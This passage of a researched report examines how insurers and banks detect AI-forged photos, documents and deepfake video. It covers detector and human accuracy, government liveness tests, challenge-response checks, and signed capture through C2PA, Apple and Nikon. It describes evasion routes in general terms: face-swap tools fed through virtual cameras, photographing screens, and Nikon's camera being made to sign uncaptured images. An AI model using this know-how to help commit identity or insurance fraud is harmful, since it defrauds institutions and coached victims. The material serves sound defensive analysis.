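Although they didn't propose it, one of their results suggests that insurers could get more accurate results by cropping a photograph to the claimed damage before testing it. Corvi2023 was 75% accurate on exchanged images when given only the edited region, compared with 55% on the whole picture. The commercial services improved too, but only to 60% and 65%. An insurer would know roughly where to crop, because a claimant who fakes damage has to put the fake where the damage is supposed to be. The experiment used the exact outline of each edit, which an insurer would have to guess, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

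### Can people do better?

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 136 volunteers without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them real. They were right 64.8% of the time. They rejected 38% of the real photographs of car damage and accepted 28% of the fakes. They did worse on receipts, calling 51% of the real ones synthetic, often because of creases, warping or uneven text. Those are normal features of thermal paper, so telling staff to look harder for flaws could make them refuse more honest customers.

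Detection depended more on which generator made an image than on what the image showed. Participants recognised 93% of images from Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic but 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, no better than chance. The fastest fifth of judgements were 72% accurate and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people spent longer on the hard images.

The volunteers knew that some images were fake, whereas a claims handler normally has no such warning. But a handler who has seen thousands of dented cars may notice things a volunteer would miss, and can compare the picture with the rest of the claim. Training may also help. Accuracy didn't improve over the 20 images in this experiment, but Li and colleagues tested 192 people and found that their accuracy rose significantly after they studied a few examples.

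Nebioglu and colleagues showed real and edited images to 153 people in ten countries. Participants recognised 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the exchanged edits, in which the original background was restored. They wrongly flagged 28.4% of the real photographs, so they were about twice as likely to flag an exchanged edit as a real photograph. That likelihood ratio of 2 is enough to justify a second look but not a refusal, and it is slightly better than the researchers suggest when they describe the 56.2% as close to guessing. Restoring the background reduced accuracy by 15.5 points for pictures of faces but made almost no difference for pictures of rooms.

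General-purpose AI models make different mistakes from people. Four models from late 2025, given the same images as Tan's volunteers, never called a real photograph fake. They caught 44% of the fakes on average, but only 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If such a model flags an image, that is strong evidence of forgery, but a pass is almost no evidence that the image is real. A real photograph is only about 1.06 times (1 / 0.94) as likely to pass as a fake from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same fakes. All four missed 39% of them, when independent errors would have produced about 10%. People's errors overlapped less with the models', but the majority of both groups was wrong on 15% of images.

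Experienced document reviewers have done no better at spotting forgeries by appearance. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents replace the owner's identity in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms with the identities of three invented applicants. The agents edited the original PDFs, so the fonts, layout and amounts did not change. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's package, without knowing that it contained forgeries.

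Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to an actual edit. All 14 concerned mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that changed within a statement or a taxpayer number that differed between forms. The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. Nobody mentioned that the bookmarks in some payslips still contained the original owner's name, though the reviewers' PDF viewers may not have displayed bookmarks.

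This is a small study by employees of a company that sells document-fraud detection, and it included no genuine packages, so nobody can tell how often the same reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. Reviewers did best on files that contradicted themselves, catching 9 of 23. They caught 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 with no contradiction. Software could compare every number in a package more reliably than a tired employee. But the contradictions existed only because the editing tool made mistakes that the researchers chose to leave in, and a forger who used one consistent set of replacements would create none.

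### A government test of document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security compared commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The document track tested seven systems, under code names, on genuine identity documents and on fraudulent ones that the department's investigators helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five systems missed the threshold for false acceptance and four missed the one for false rejection. Microblink (2026), the vendor with the best overall result, gives the threshold as 10%.

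Two vendors have identified themselves, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their exact rates. The last column below is calculated from the error rates.

| System | Genuine documents refused | Fraudulent documents passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% | 110 |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% | 7.2 |
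| Unnamed system (DVS 4) | Over 97% | Over 10% | Below 0.3 |

The unnamed system rejected nearly everyone and still accepted more than one fake in ten. A fake was over three times as likely to pass as a genuine document, so a bank using the system should have trusted a document less after the system approved it. Incode's system would reject hardly any honest applicants, but it would accept about one fake in eight.

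Published accounts disagree about which documents the test used. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California. Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, but gives the figure as 24 states on its webinar page, *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). The difference matters to buyers because a good score on two states' licences would be weak evidence about performance on other states' licences. Incode says the full results are on the Maryland Test Facility's website.

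Microblink also says the test images came from several smartphone models. The rates therefore indicate how the products handle physical fakes in front of a camera, but are a poor guide to how they handle injected files. They also cover only seven products at one point in time. The gap between 0.88% and 13.79% shows that the choice of product matters a great deal.

### Comparing a video with the portrait

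In an identity check, a detector can use a second image of what should be the same person, which it lacks when checking a photograph of a car. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares the applicant's video with the registered portrait, such as the photo on an identity document.

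Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, an identity vector, which should stay much the same for one person across different pictures. Let *f*(*x*ₜ) be the vector for frame *t* of the video and *f*(*p*) the vector for the portrait. The detector calculates two differences for each frame:

- *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*x*ₜ), the change in apparent identity from one frame to the next
- *f*(*x*ₜ) − *f*(*p*), the distance between the face in the frame and the portrait

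A deepfake can look right in each frame while the person's apparent identity changes slightly between frames. Another network uses both series over 64 frames to classify the video as real or fake. The team trained it on 403 real and 850 fake videos from a Korean collection, which included swapped faces and real faces with artificial movements.

The researchers scored the new detector by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Its AUC was 21.5 points higher than that of an earlier method that used only the changes between frames when both were tested on a different collection of videos, Celeb-DF, but only 1.5 points higher on videos from the Korean collection. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger face recognition model, which the team also found helpful. Two other detectors were more accurate on clean video, but the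 new one lost much less accuracy when the researchers blurred the picture. Blur is common in video from customers' phones.

The method assumes that the portrait is genuine. It would suit cases like the ABN AMRO fraud, where the identity documents were real and the selfies were doctored, provided the bank asked for video. It would not have helped against the Hong Kong group, which forged the portraits. The tests used portraits taken from other videos, and these are usually cleaner than a photograph of a small picture on a plastic card. Liveness tests separately address whether the person in the video is physically present.

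### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, each with one file, and 2% of the files are forged. Its detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 forged files and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, so only 27% of the 670 flagged files are forged.

An alarm is fairly strong evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, but it raises the odds of forgery only from 1:49 to 18:49, so the flagged item is still more likely to be genuine than forged.

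Few of the results above justify assuming a 90% catch rate. The next table repeats the calculation with the best document result from Fu and colleagues, and with Sightengine's performance on exchanged edits in Nebioglu and colleagues' study, where its false alarm rate works out at about 1%.

| Detector | Forgeries caught | Genuine files flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Forgeries missed |
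|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Best of six on documents | 59% | 5% | 119 | 490 | 20% | 81 |
| Sightengine, exchanged edits | 12% | 1% | 24 | 98 | 20% | 176 |

A "right" alarm here means only that the file is forged, not that the claim is false.

None of these detectors is sound, because a forger can choose which fake to submit. Anyone can use the commercial services, so a forger can test a batch of fake images privately and submit one that the detector misses. If a detector catches 90% of forgeries and each attempt is independent, finding such an image takes ten tries on average.

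Despite these limits, there is still a good case for detection, because an insurer can use an alarm to decide which claims to inspect rather than which to reject. If the insurer inspected 670 cars at random, it would expect to find about 13 forgeries, whereas inspecting the 670 that the illustrative detector flagged would find 180. The only added cost would be running the software, and the other 9,330 claimants would have no extra work.

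The savings can be large. If an inspection costs £100 and always settles the matter, and each forged claim would cost the insurer £1,800, inspecting every car would cost £1,000,000 and prevent £360,000 of fraud. Inspecting only the flagged cars would cost £67,000 and prevent £324,000. Even with the detector that misses 88% of forgeries, £12,200 of inspections would prevent £43,200 of losses, before the cost of the software. A detector that misses most forgeries can therefore still be worth using to choose which claims to inspect.

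The case for detection is much weaker when an insurer treats unflagged claims as genuine. With the illustrative detector, 0.2% of unflagged claims contain a forgery, compared with 2% of all claims. With the weakest detector in the table, 1.8% of unflagged claims do, so a handler who checked a claim less carefully because it wasn't flagged would be relying on almost no evidence.

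## Can a live, unpredictable request expose a forgery?

A live request prevents a forger from testing a batch of fakes in private and submitting one that the detector misses. If a bank's app asks an applicant to turn left, cover one eye and then smile, with a few seconds for each, a forger has to produce convincing pictures on the spot and can't throw away the bad ones.

### How the protocol works

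In challenge-response, the verifier picks a random request after the session begins, and the submitter must answer before a deadline. The verifier then checks that the answer is correct (for example, that the head turned left), that it arrived on time, and that the recording is continuous and shows the same person throughout. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022), an early study of challenges for video calls, adds that a request should have adjustable details, such as the angle of a head turn, so that a forger can't predict the exact instruction.

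The app needs to check that the responses form one continuous recording, because a forger could assemble them from clips prepared in advance. Suppose the app draws five requests in a row from a list of ten. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, so a single prerecorded sequence has one chance in 100,000 of matching. But a forger could prepare ten short clips, one for each request, and play them in whatever order the app asks for. Every answer would be correct and prompt, and only the joins between clips would reveal the fraud.

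The chance that a forgery passes is at most the sum of two terms:

P(forgery passes) ≤ *g* + *s*

Here *g* is the chance that a prepared answer fits the request, and *s* is the chance that an answer synthesised live is accepted. The verifier can make *g* tiny by adding requests and checking for joins, but has much less control over *s*, which depends on the forger's software.

In a cryptographic challenge, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and a device returns a signature calculated from that number and a secret key. As long as the key stays secret and the signature scheme is secure, *s* is negligible however good image generators become. A phone that signs its photographs relies on such a key. A head turn involves no secret, so anyone with a fast enough generator can fake one, and a check that worked last year may fail this year because generators have improved.

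Some generators can already satisfy the simplest requests. In their model of an attack on a bank's identity check, Amada and colleagues assume that a live deepfake can copy any facial movement the check requires. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) describes how a video from a free face-swap tool passed a test for blinks and eye movements, though the researchers had written the test themselves. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), an earlier team got past representative commercial liveness systems with a face model animated from a single photograph.

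Researchers therefore began to use the request to make generators produce mistakes. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking callers for something that generators are known to produce badly, then searching the response for distortions. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for phone calls and separately checked whether the caller did the task, sounded real, kept the same identity and answered in time. A detector still makes the decision in this design, but the verifier chooses what it analyzes.

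### What to ask for

| Request | What a live forger has to produce | Honest people who may struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the head or change expression | The victim's face at unusual angles, in step with the forger's own | People with a stiff neck or facial paralysis |
| Pass a hand or an object before the face | A clean, moving edge between the object and the false face | People with limited use of their hands |
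| Face a screen that changes colour | Skin that reflects the right colour at the right moment | People in bright sunlight or sensitive to flashing light |
| Say a random phrase, perhaps in a whisper | The victim's voice, speaking in an unusual way | People who can't speak, or don't know the language |
| Tilt an identity document | A hologram that changes correctly with the angle | People with unsteady hands |
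| Film a damaged car as an adjuster directs | Damage that stays fixed to the panel as the camera moves | People with a poor signal, or whose car is already at a garage |

Coloured light requires the least effort from an honest user. In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, Gerstner and Farid (2022) change what the caller's computer display shows, which changes the light on the caller's face in a known way, and software measures whether the face in the video changes to match. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes a similar method that checks the caller's cornea for the reflection of a pattern shown on the screen. In *Shaking the Fake* (2024), the verifier instead makes the caller's phone vibrate, which blurs a real face in a way that a deepfake may not fully reproduce.

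These methods all test whether the picture obeys some physical rule that the generator's makers neglected. Once the makers know about the test, they can try to add the missing tint, reflection or blur.

### From GOTCHA to current face-swap tools

For GOTCHA, 47 people performed eight challenges on video, and the researchers used three generators to make each person impersonate the others. This produced about 56,000 short videos, nearly all of them fake. Human viewers separated real from fake with an AUC of 88.6%, and the team's own software reached 80.1%. Two existing detectors scored 50% and 54%, hardly better than guessing, probably because they hadn't been trained on faces with hands and masks in front of them.

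How badly the deepfakes degraded depended heavily on the request. The team scored degradation from 0 to 100%, and the average was 13% with no request, 27% for head movements and 91% when the person put a hand over their face. Often the deepfake failed to show the action at all rather than looking distorted, for instance because the hand vanished behind the false face.

The researchers then spent about three weeks training a stronger generator on varied footage of each target, and added a segmentation module, which separates the face from whatever is in front of it. This version handled hands and objects far better, but a sequence of four challenges still raised its degradation score to nearly 90%. The test covered only ten identities, and the team acknowledged that a future generator might pass every challenge.

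Voice challenges also became outdated quickly. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) collected 18,600 recordings from 100 people performing 20 audio tasks and made 1.6 million cloned versions. Software separated real from cloned speech with an AUC of 56.0% when people read normally and 88.7% when they did the more revealing tasks, which included whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and talking over a recording. But six of the nine challenges from *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, published only a year earlier, were ineffective against the voice converter used in this study.

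PITCH also tested who should judge the answers. On a harder set of recordings, people working alone were 72.6% accurate and software alone was 87.7% accurate. When software advised people and decided the cases they were unsure about, accuracy was 84.5%, slightly lower than with software alone. A call centre might still want an employee to make the decision.

The newest evidence comes from *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 impersonating someone else with DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, two public face-swap tools. A virtual camera (software that appears to an application as a real webcam) fed the false face to the verifier, so the study tested injection. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five to nine random gestures.

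A detector that nobody had trained on either tool reached an AUC of 0.878 on the still segment and 0.988 on the average of the gesture segments. Some of that improvement may come from having more video to average, since the experiment had no equally long still segment for comparison. The results for single types of gesture are less impressive:

| Request | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
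|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face was the best challenge in GOTCHA, but against FaceFusion it worked worse than no challenge at all. FaceFusion ran with an optional mask that keeps hands in front of the false face, the same kind of improvement the GOTCHA team built for its stronger opponent. Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the mask, so they can't be sure it caused the drop. With only six volunteers, most of the differences in the table could also be chance. Of the team's eight comparisons, only the drop for covering the face against FaceFusion has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

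Preparing an impersonation has also become easier. The GOTCHA team reported that a high-quality face swap typically needed about 4,000 varied images of the victim and up to a week of training. Ready-made tools needed far less but broke down more easily. Firc and colleagues gave FaceFusion only four photographs of each victim.

### Can a deadline catch a generator?

A live fake takes time to compute. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes a test based on this delay. A target on the screen changes position and brightness at random, and the verifier measures how the eye responds. If a real eye takes time *μ* to respond and the forger's software adds *τ*, the verifier observes *μ* + *τ*. The score falls in proportion to *τ*², so a forger who halves the added delay with a faster graphics card removes three quarters of the penalty.

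Firc and colleagues measured the delay. The median time to satisfy the checking software was 3.1 seconds for genuine users, 3.6 for impostors using FaceFusion and 4.0 for those using DeepFaceLive. Average response time alone separated genuine from fake sessions with an AUC of 0.732, so a randomly chosen impostor was faster than a randomly chosen honest person about 27% of the time. A deadline strict enough to stop most impostors would also exclude many honest people.

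Delay is more useful when combined with visual evidence. Covering the face gave the weakest visual evidence against FaceFusion but the clearest timing difference of any request. A verifier that records both makes the forger choose between a fast, rough fake and a slow, careful one. The timing difference also includes the virtual camera's delay, so a bank would have to measure it on its own system before setting a limit on delay.

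### What the government's liveness tests cover

Vendors divide liveness detection into passive and active systems. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) defines passive systems as examining a selfie or video that the user has already taken, and active systems as requiring real-time interaction, such as blinking or moving the head.

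The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose document track exposed such large differences between products, also tested 6 active and 12 passive liveness systems. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, 645 volunteers took part. The test used three classes of attack:

- Class A: cheap attacks, such as printouts and videos replayed on a screen
- Class B: moderate effort, such as masks or cut-out photographs
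- Class C: specialised hardware or other expensive methods

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive systems met the threshold for false rejections of honest users, but only one, Paravision's, met the threshold for false acceptances of attacks. Of the six active systems, three met the threshold for false acceptances, but only two met the one for false rejections. Idemia's was the only active system to meet every threshold.

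| System | Track | Attacks passed | Honest users refused | Time | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds | 96.3% |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds | 93% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds | Not measured |

Paravision says its system is about ten times faster than Idemia's, but the organisers timed different things. The active figure covers the whole transaction, including the time a person spends following instructions, while the passive figure covers only the software's analysis of an existing image.

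Identy.io's system was the most secure "active" system in the Rally, but it didn't require users to perform a challenge. The company's own announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), describes the product as "entirely passive, requiring no gestures or user actions". The company entered the active track because that track tests the complete capture process with live users. The Rally therefore can't show whether asking users to perform a challenge helps.

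A system that blocks expensive attacks may still fail against cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack but missed the overall threshold, so it must have accepted some simpler fakes.

An earlier demonstration by the same department found even wider differences. It tested 6 active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives a median error rate of 2% on screen and printout attacks, but one system let 88% of them through. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median active system worked for honest users 85% of the time, and the worst worked 41% of the time.

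The later results look better partly because the later standard was more lenient. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* explains that the demonstration's benchmark for both kinds of error was below 3%. No active system met it for honest users. The Rally allowed systems to refuse up to 5% of honest users. Idemia's Rally figures, 3.3% and 4.8%, would both have missed the earlier benchmark.

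Neither event tested injection. Intelligence Community News's *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* reproduces the organisers' announcement of the Rally's liveness phase, which lists photographs, displays and face masks, all of them presentation attacks. Identy.io itself treats injection as a separate threat. A bank worried about virtual cameras can learn more from Firc and colleagues' 108 sessions in Brno, even though they had few volunteers, than from either government test.

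Buyers can easily confuse tests for presentation attacks, which show a fake to the camera, with tests for injection attacks, which bypass the camera. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules for an industry certificate, added deepfake videos to its presentation attacks. A product can therefore pass a test that includes deepfakes without anyone having tried to bypass its camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* notes that a European standard for identity proofing now requires independent testing against CEN/TS 18099, the specification for injection attacks.

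### Inspecting a car by live video

Insurers can use the same protocol for damage, through the adjuster-directed video that Debevoise suggests. The adjuster might ask the driver with the crushed door to start at the number plate, walk to the door without a break in the video, and then run a finger along the crease. The continuous shot ties the damage to the insured car. The finger makes it harder to add a false dent to live video, because the dent has to stay fixed to the panel and disappear behind the hand at the right moments.

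Face-swap tools have become better at handling this same problem of objects in front of a false surface. GOTCHA, PITCH and the Brno study tested faces and voices, so their error rates are weak evidence about cars. A dent added to video may be harder to fake than a face, because far fewer people have built tools for it, or easier, because viewers are less sensitive to small errors in sheet metal.

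Live inspection also misses some false claims. A real dent that is older than the policy will look real from every angle, although a close-up might reveal rust. The adjuster can't tell from the video whether the garage on the invoice exists, either. The main improvement over three photographs is that the adjuster can follow up on anything odd, such as a reflection that doesn't bend at the dent, before the claimant has time to prepare an answer.

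Inspecting all 10,000 claims at ten minutes each would take adjusters about 1,670 hours. Inspecting only the 670 claims that the illustrative detector flagged would take about 112 hours. The total burden on claimants would fall in the same proportion, since most would not have to book a call or go back to the car.

### Honest people who fail, and victims who pass

Active checks have rejected many honest people. In the government's earlier demonstration, active systems failed 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Transactions took between 22 and 40 seconds, and satisfaction ranged from 70% to 92%. Firc and colleagues' complete system accepted 2 of 72 attacks but rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). The team also discarded an uncounted number of sessions that timed out, so honest attempts could fail more often in normal use.

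Liveness is usually one of several checks a user must pass. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the US government evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness, face matching and document products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in such findings, but the figure comes from the government's own analysis.

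Passive checks are easier on users, but not in all conditions. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. Low light raised the odds of rejecting an honest person about fourfold compared with office light, and letting an app take the picture without staff guidance roughly doubled them. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in near darkness. Only one of the nine kept its false rejection rate below 3% in every condition. A passive check may be better for someone who can't turn their head, but it may not be for someone applying from a dim room.

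Offering a choice of requests would help people with disabilities, but it would also let forgers pick the request they can fake most easily. If an applicant who can't move their head may read a phrase aloud instead, an impostor with a good voice converter can claim the same difficulty.

Coached victims are a harder problem because the fraudster has nothing to fake. Some of the ABN AMRO victims had answered an advert for a flat. A fraudster could tell people like them that the landlord needs a short video check. They would turn their heads and read out the phrase themselves while someone else took control of the new account. The challenge would work correctly, because the right person would be in front of the camera. It would also pass the Hong Kong group, whose forgeries were in the documents.

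The best argument for challenges is that they slow down large-scale fraud. A script can upload a thousand prepared selfies overnight. If each live session takes five minutes of a person's attention, a thousand applications take 83 hours, and the recordings from one session are little use in the next. That may make an account worth a few hundred euros an unattractive target, even if a determined impostor could beat the check. But challenges only slow fraud this much if a person has to operate the fake. GOTCHA already described tools that animate a face from text, and a forger could connect one to software that reads the app's instructions. Each further attempt would then take mainly computer time.

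## Can a device prove what its camera recorded?

Unlike a head turn, device attestation relies on a secret. The device's protected hardware holds a cryptographic key that even its owner can't read. Some phones and cameras also sign individual photographs. A forger who can't fake the signature has to attack the device or use it to photograph something misleading.

### How attestation works

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Suppose the driver with the crushed door uses the insurer's own app. Attestation then takes five steps:

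1. The phone creates a key pair inside protected hardware, such as a separate security chip. The chip signs data on request but never releases the private key.
2. The manufacturer, or the company behind the operating system, issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the public key belongs to genuine hardware. Another certificate may vouch for that issuer, and so on up to a root key that the insurer already trusts.
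3. The insurer's server sends a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing that number and details of the phone and the app.
5. The insurer checks every signature in the chain, the number and the details. It also checks that no issuer has revoked a certificate, meaning withdrawn it early.

The random number stops a forger from replaying an old statement. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can prepare a statement for each.

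Google's version is Android Key Attestation. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, a Google blog post (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), it lets a server verify that a key was created inside protected hardware, and that the device is a genuine physical phone that started an approved version of Android. The server can also identify the app that requested the key and check how recently the phone received security patches. Apple's equivalent for app developers, App Attest, certifies a key in the iPhone's protected hardware and the app that uses it. It gives the server less information about the operating system and can't reliably show whether the operating system has been compromised.

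Attesting a phone is not the same as attesting an app or a photograph.

| What the signature covers | What the insurer learns | What a forger can still try |
|---|---|---|
| The device | A genuine phone started approved software | Run a dishonest app on a genuine phone |
| The app | The insurer's own, unmodified app is running | Compromise the operating system and feed the app false camera data |
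| The photograph | A certified camera app or sensor signed this image | Point the camera at a screen |

An insurer can get some of the third kind of assurance from its own app. The app takes the photograph, computes a *hash* (a short digest that changes if any part of the file changes), and signs the hash together with the insurer's random number. This ties the photograph to one claim and one moment. But the app receives the image from the operating system, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the software between the sensor and the app.

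### Which devices sign photographs

The main standard for signed photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA file carries a record of how a device or program made the image, a hash of the image, and a signature over both. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entries. If somebody changes the picture in other software, the hash no longer matches. Somebody can also remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot, but most genuine photographs have no such record either.

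Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach C2PA credentials to every JPEG taken with the built-in camera app. Leica, Sony and Canon have also sold cameras, mostly aimed at professionals, that can sign photos. Nikon added signing to one model and suspended the feature within days.

A photograph with valid credentials may still have been edited. Google Photos attaches credentials to images that people edit with AI, so a driver who uses it to repaint a car door in a photograph may end up with a valid file whose record mentions AI editing. An insurer has to read the record as well as check the signature.

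Apple has built a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA-based approaches leave the record open to compromise at any point in the editing chain because they attach it after capture. In Apple's design, the sensor itself does the signing, a process Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Gregory has worked on trustworthy capture tools for human rights groups for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

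Each sensor generates a key on the factory line, and Apple certifies the public half. When the owner chooses the new mode, the camera restarts in a strict state and the sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware. The phone's security chip then signs the accompanying details, such as zoom and exposure. The owner can later send the resulting "digital negative" to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs in that phone, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and add Apple's signature.

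This could help the driver who sharpens a photo with AI. The phone keeps an ordinary picture that the driver can edit freely, and the reference image still shows what the sensor captured.

### What a valid signature proves

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the file since signing? | Yes |
| Did a certified device or app sign it? | Yes, if the key is still secret |
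| Did the camera's sensor record these pixels? | Only if everything between the sensor and the key worked as intended |
| When did the camera take it? | Roughly, if the file includes trusted timestamps |
| Is this a real car, not a picture of one? | No |
| Is it the insured car, and is the dent newer than the policy? | No |
| Who took the photograph? | No |

A fake scene can get a valid signature in four ways. A forger can break the signature scheme, steal a key, make a genuine device sign data that its camera didn't record, or show the camera a fake. The chance that a forgery passes is therefore at most the sum of four terms:

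P(forgery passes) ≤ *p*(scheme) + *p*(key) + *p*(device) + *p*(fake scene)

Cryptographers design signature schemes to make the first term negligible. Reducing it further would not reduce the other three, which are much harder to estimate. Signed capture is therefore sound only to the extent that an insurer can justify a limit on all four.

Timestamps help prevent old photographs from being passed off as new. According to Apple's paper, quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), an iPhone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average. The last token before capture gives the earliest possible time of capture, and another requested afterwards gives the latest. Suppose an insurer asks a driver at 10:00 for a photograph of a dent, the phone's last token dates from 9:50, and the next arrives at 10:03. The insurer then knows that the driver took the photograph between 9:50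 and 10:03. This rules out a picture from last year, but it doesn't prove that the driver took the photograph after the request or show how old the dent is.

### Photographing a screen

The easiest way to fool a signing camera is to point it at a good monitor displaying a fake image. The sensor really records light from the monitor, so the signature is valid and every statement in the file can be accurate. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design. Apple runs a private AI model on the raw data to check that it looks like the output of its sensors. But Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the model also checks for photographs of screens, as specialist capture apps have done for some time.

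A depth sensor, which measures the distance to many points in the scene, can expose a photograph of a monitor because the monitor is flat. Sony has added depth information to signed photographs on some cameras for this reason. The check works well for a face or a car, but a genuine invoice or driving licence is as flat as a screen. The hardware must also sign the depth readings, or a forger could replace them.

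The distance at which the lens focused is another clue. If a picture shows a whole car but the camera focused at 40 centimetres, it was probably photographing a smaller picture of a car. When the camera moves sideways, a real car's nearby wing mirror shifts against the wall behind it, while everything on a monitor moves together. A forger could defeat the focus check with a large screen placed further away, and could try to defeat the movement check by redrawing the scene as the camera moves.

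Phones also contain motion sensors, and a person taking a selfie moves the phone in a characteristic way. They tilt it upright, hold it still for about a second after the picture, then lower it. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* tests whether software can use this pattern to recognise fakes. Several of the researchers work for Candour, a Finnish company whose field is identity verification. They collected 375 genuine recordings from 30 people, all sitting down and all using the same model of phone, an Honor 200. They trained the software on genuine recordings only and set its threshold to refuse about 1% of them. Then they tried three simulated attacks, with these results for two of the methods:

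| Simulated attack | Recordings | Accepted by ROCKAD | Accepted by QUANT+3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, facing a face on another screen | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Phone in the hand, facing another screen | 11 | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Genuine recording with the time of the selfie shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Average of the three rates | 35 | 43.8% | 32.0% |

ROCKAD refused no genuine recordings in the test, and QUANT+3-NN refused 2.37%. A pass from QUANT+3-NN therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (0.976 / 0.32), and a pass from ROCKAD has one of about 2.3. Either pass is modest evidence, but the check requires no effort from the user and takes only a few milliseconds.

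The individual rates are very uncertain because there were few attacks. The 18.2% is two recordings out of 11. Even if the software accepted 39% of attacks with the phone on a table, it would have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

The researchers left out of scope an important injection attack, in which someone holds a compromised phone normally while software replaces the camera's output. The motion sensors then record a real hand's movements, so motion data can't expose the attack, though device attestation might if it reveals that the phone is compromised. The study is also weak evidence about motor claims, because people walking round a car move a phone differently from people sitting down to take a selfie.

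### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon's experience shows that signed capture can fail without anyone breaking the cryptography. On 27 August 2025, the company released new software for its Z6III camera. Nikon (2025) said the signing function would enable users "to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a problem. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to make the camera sign image data it hadn't captured. Nikon suspended the service in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner without needing to extract the key.

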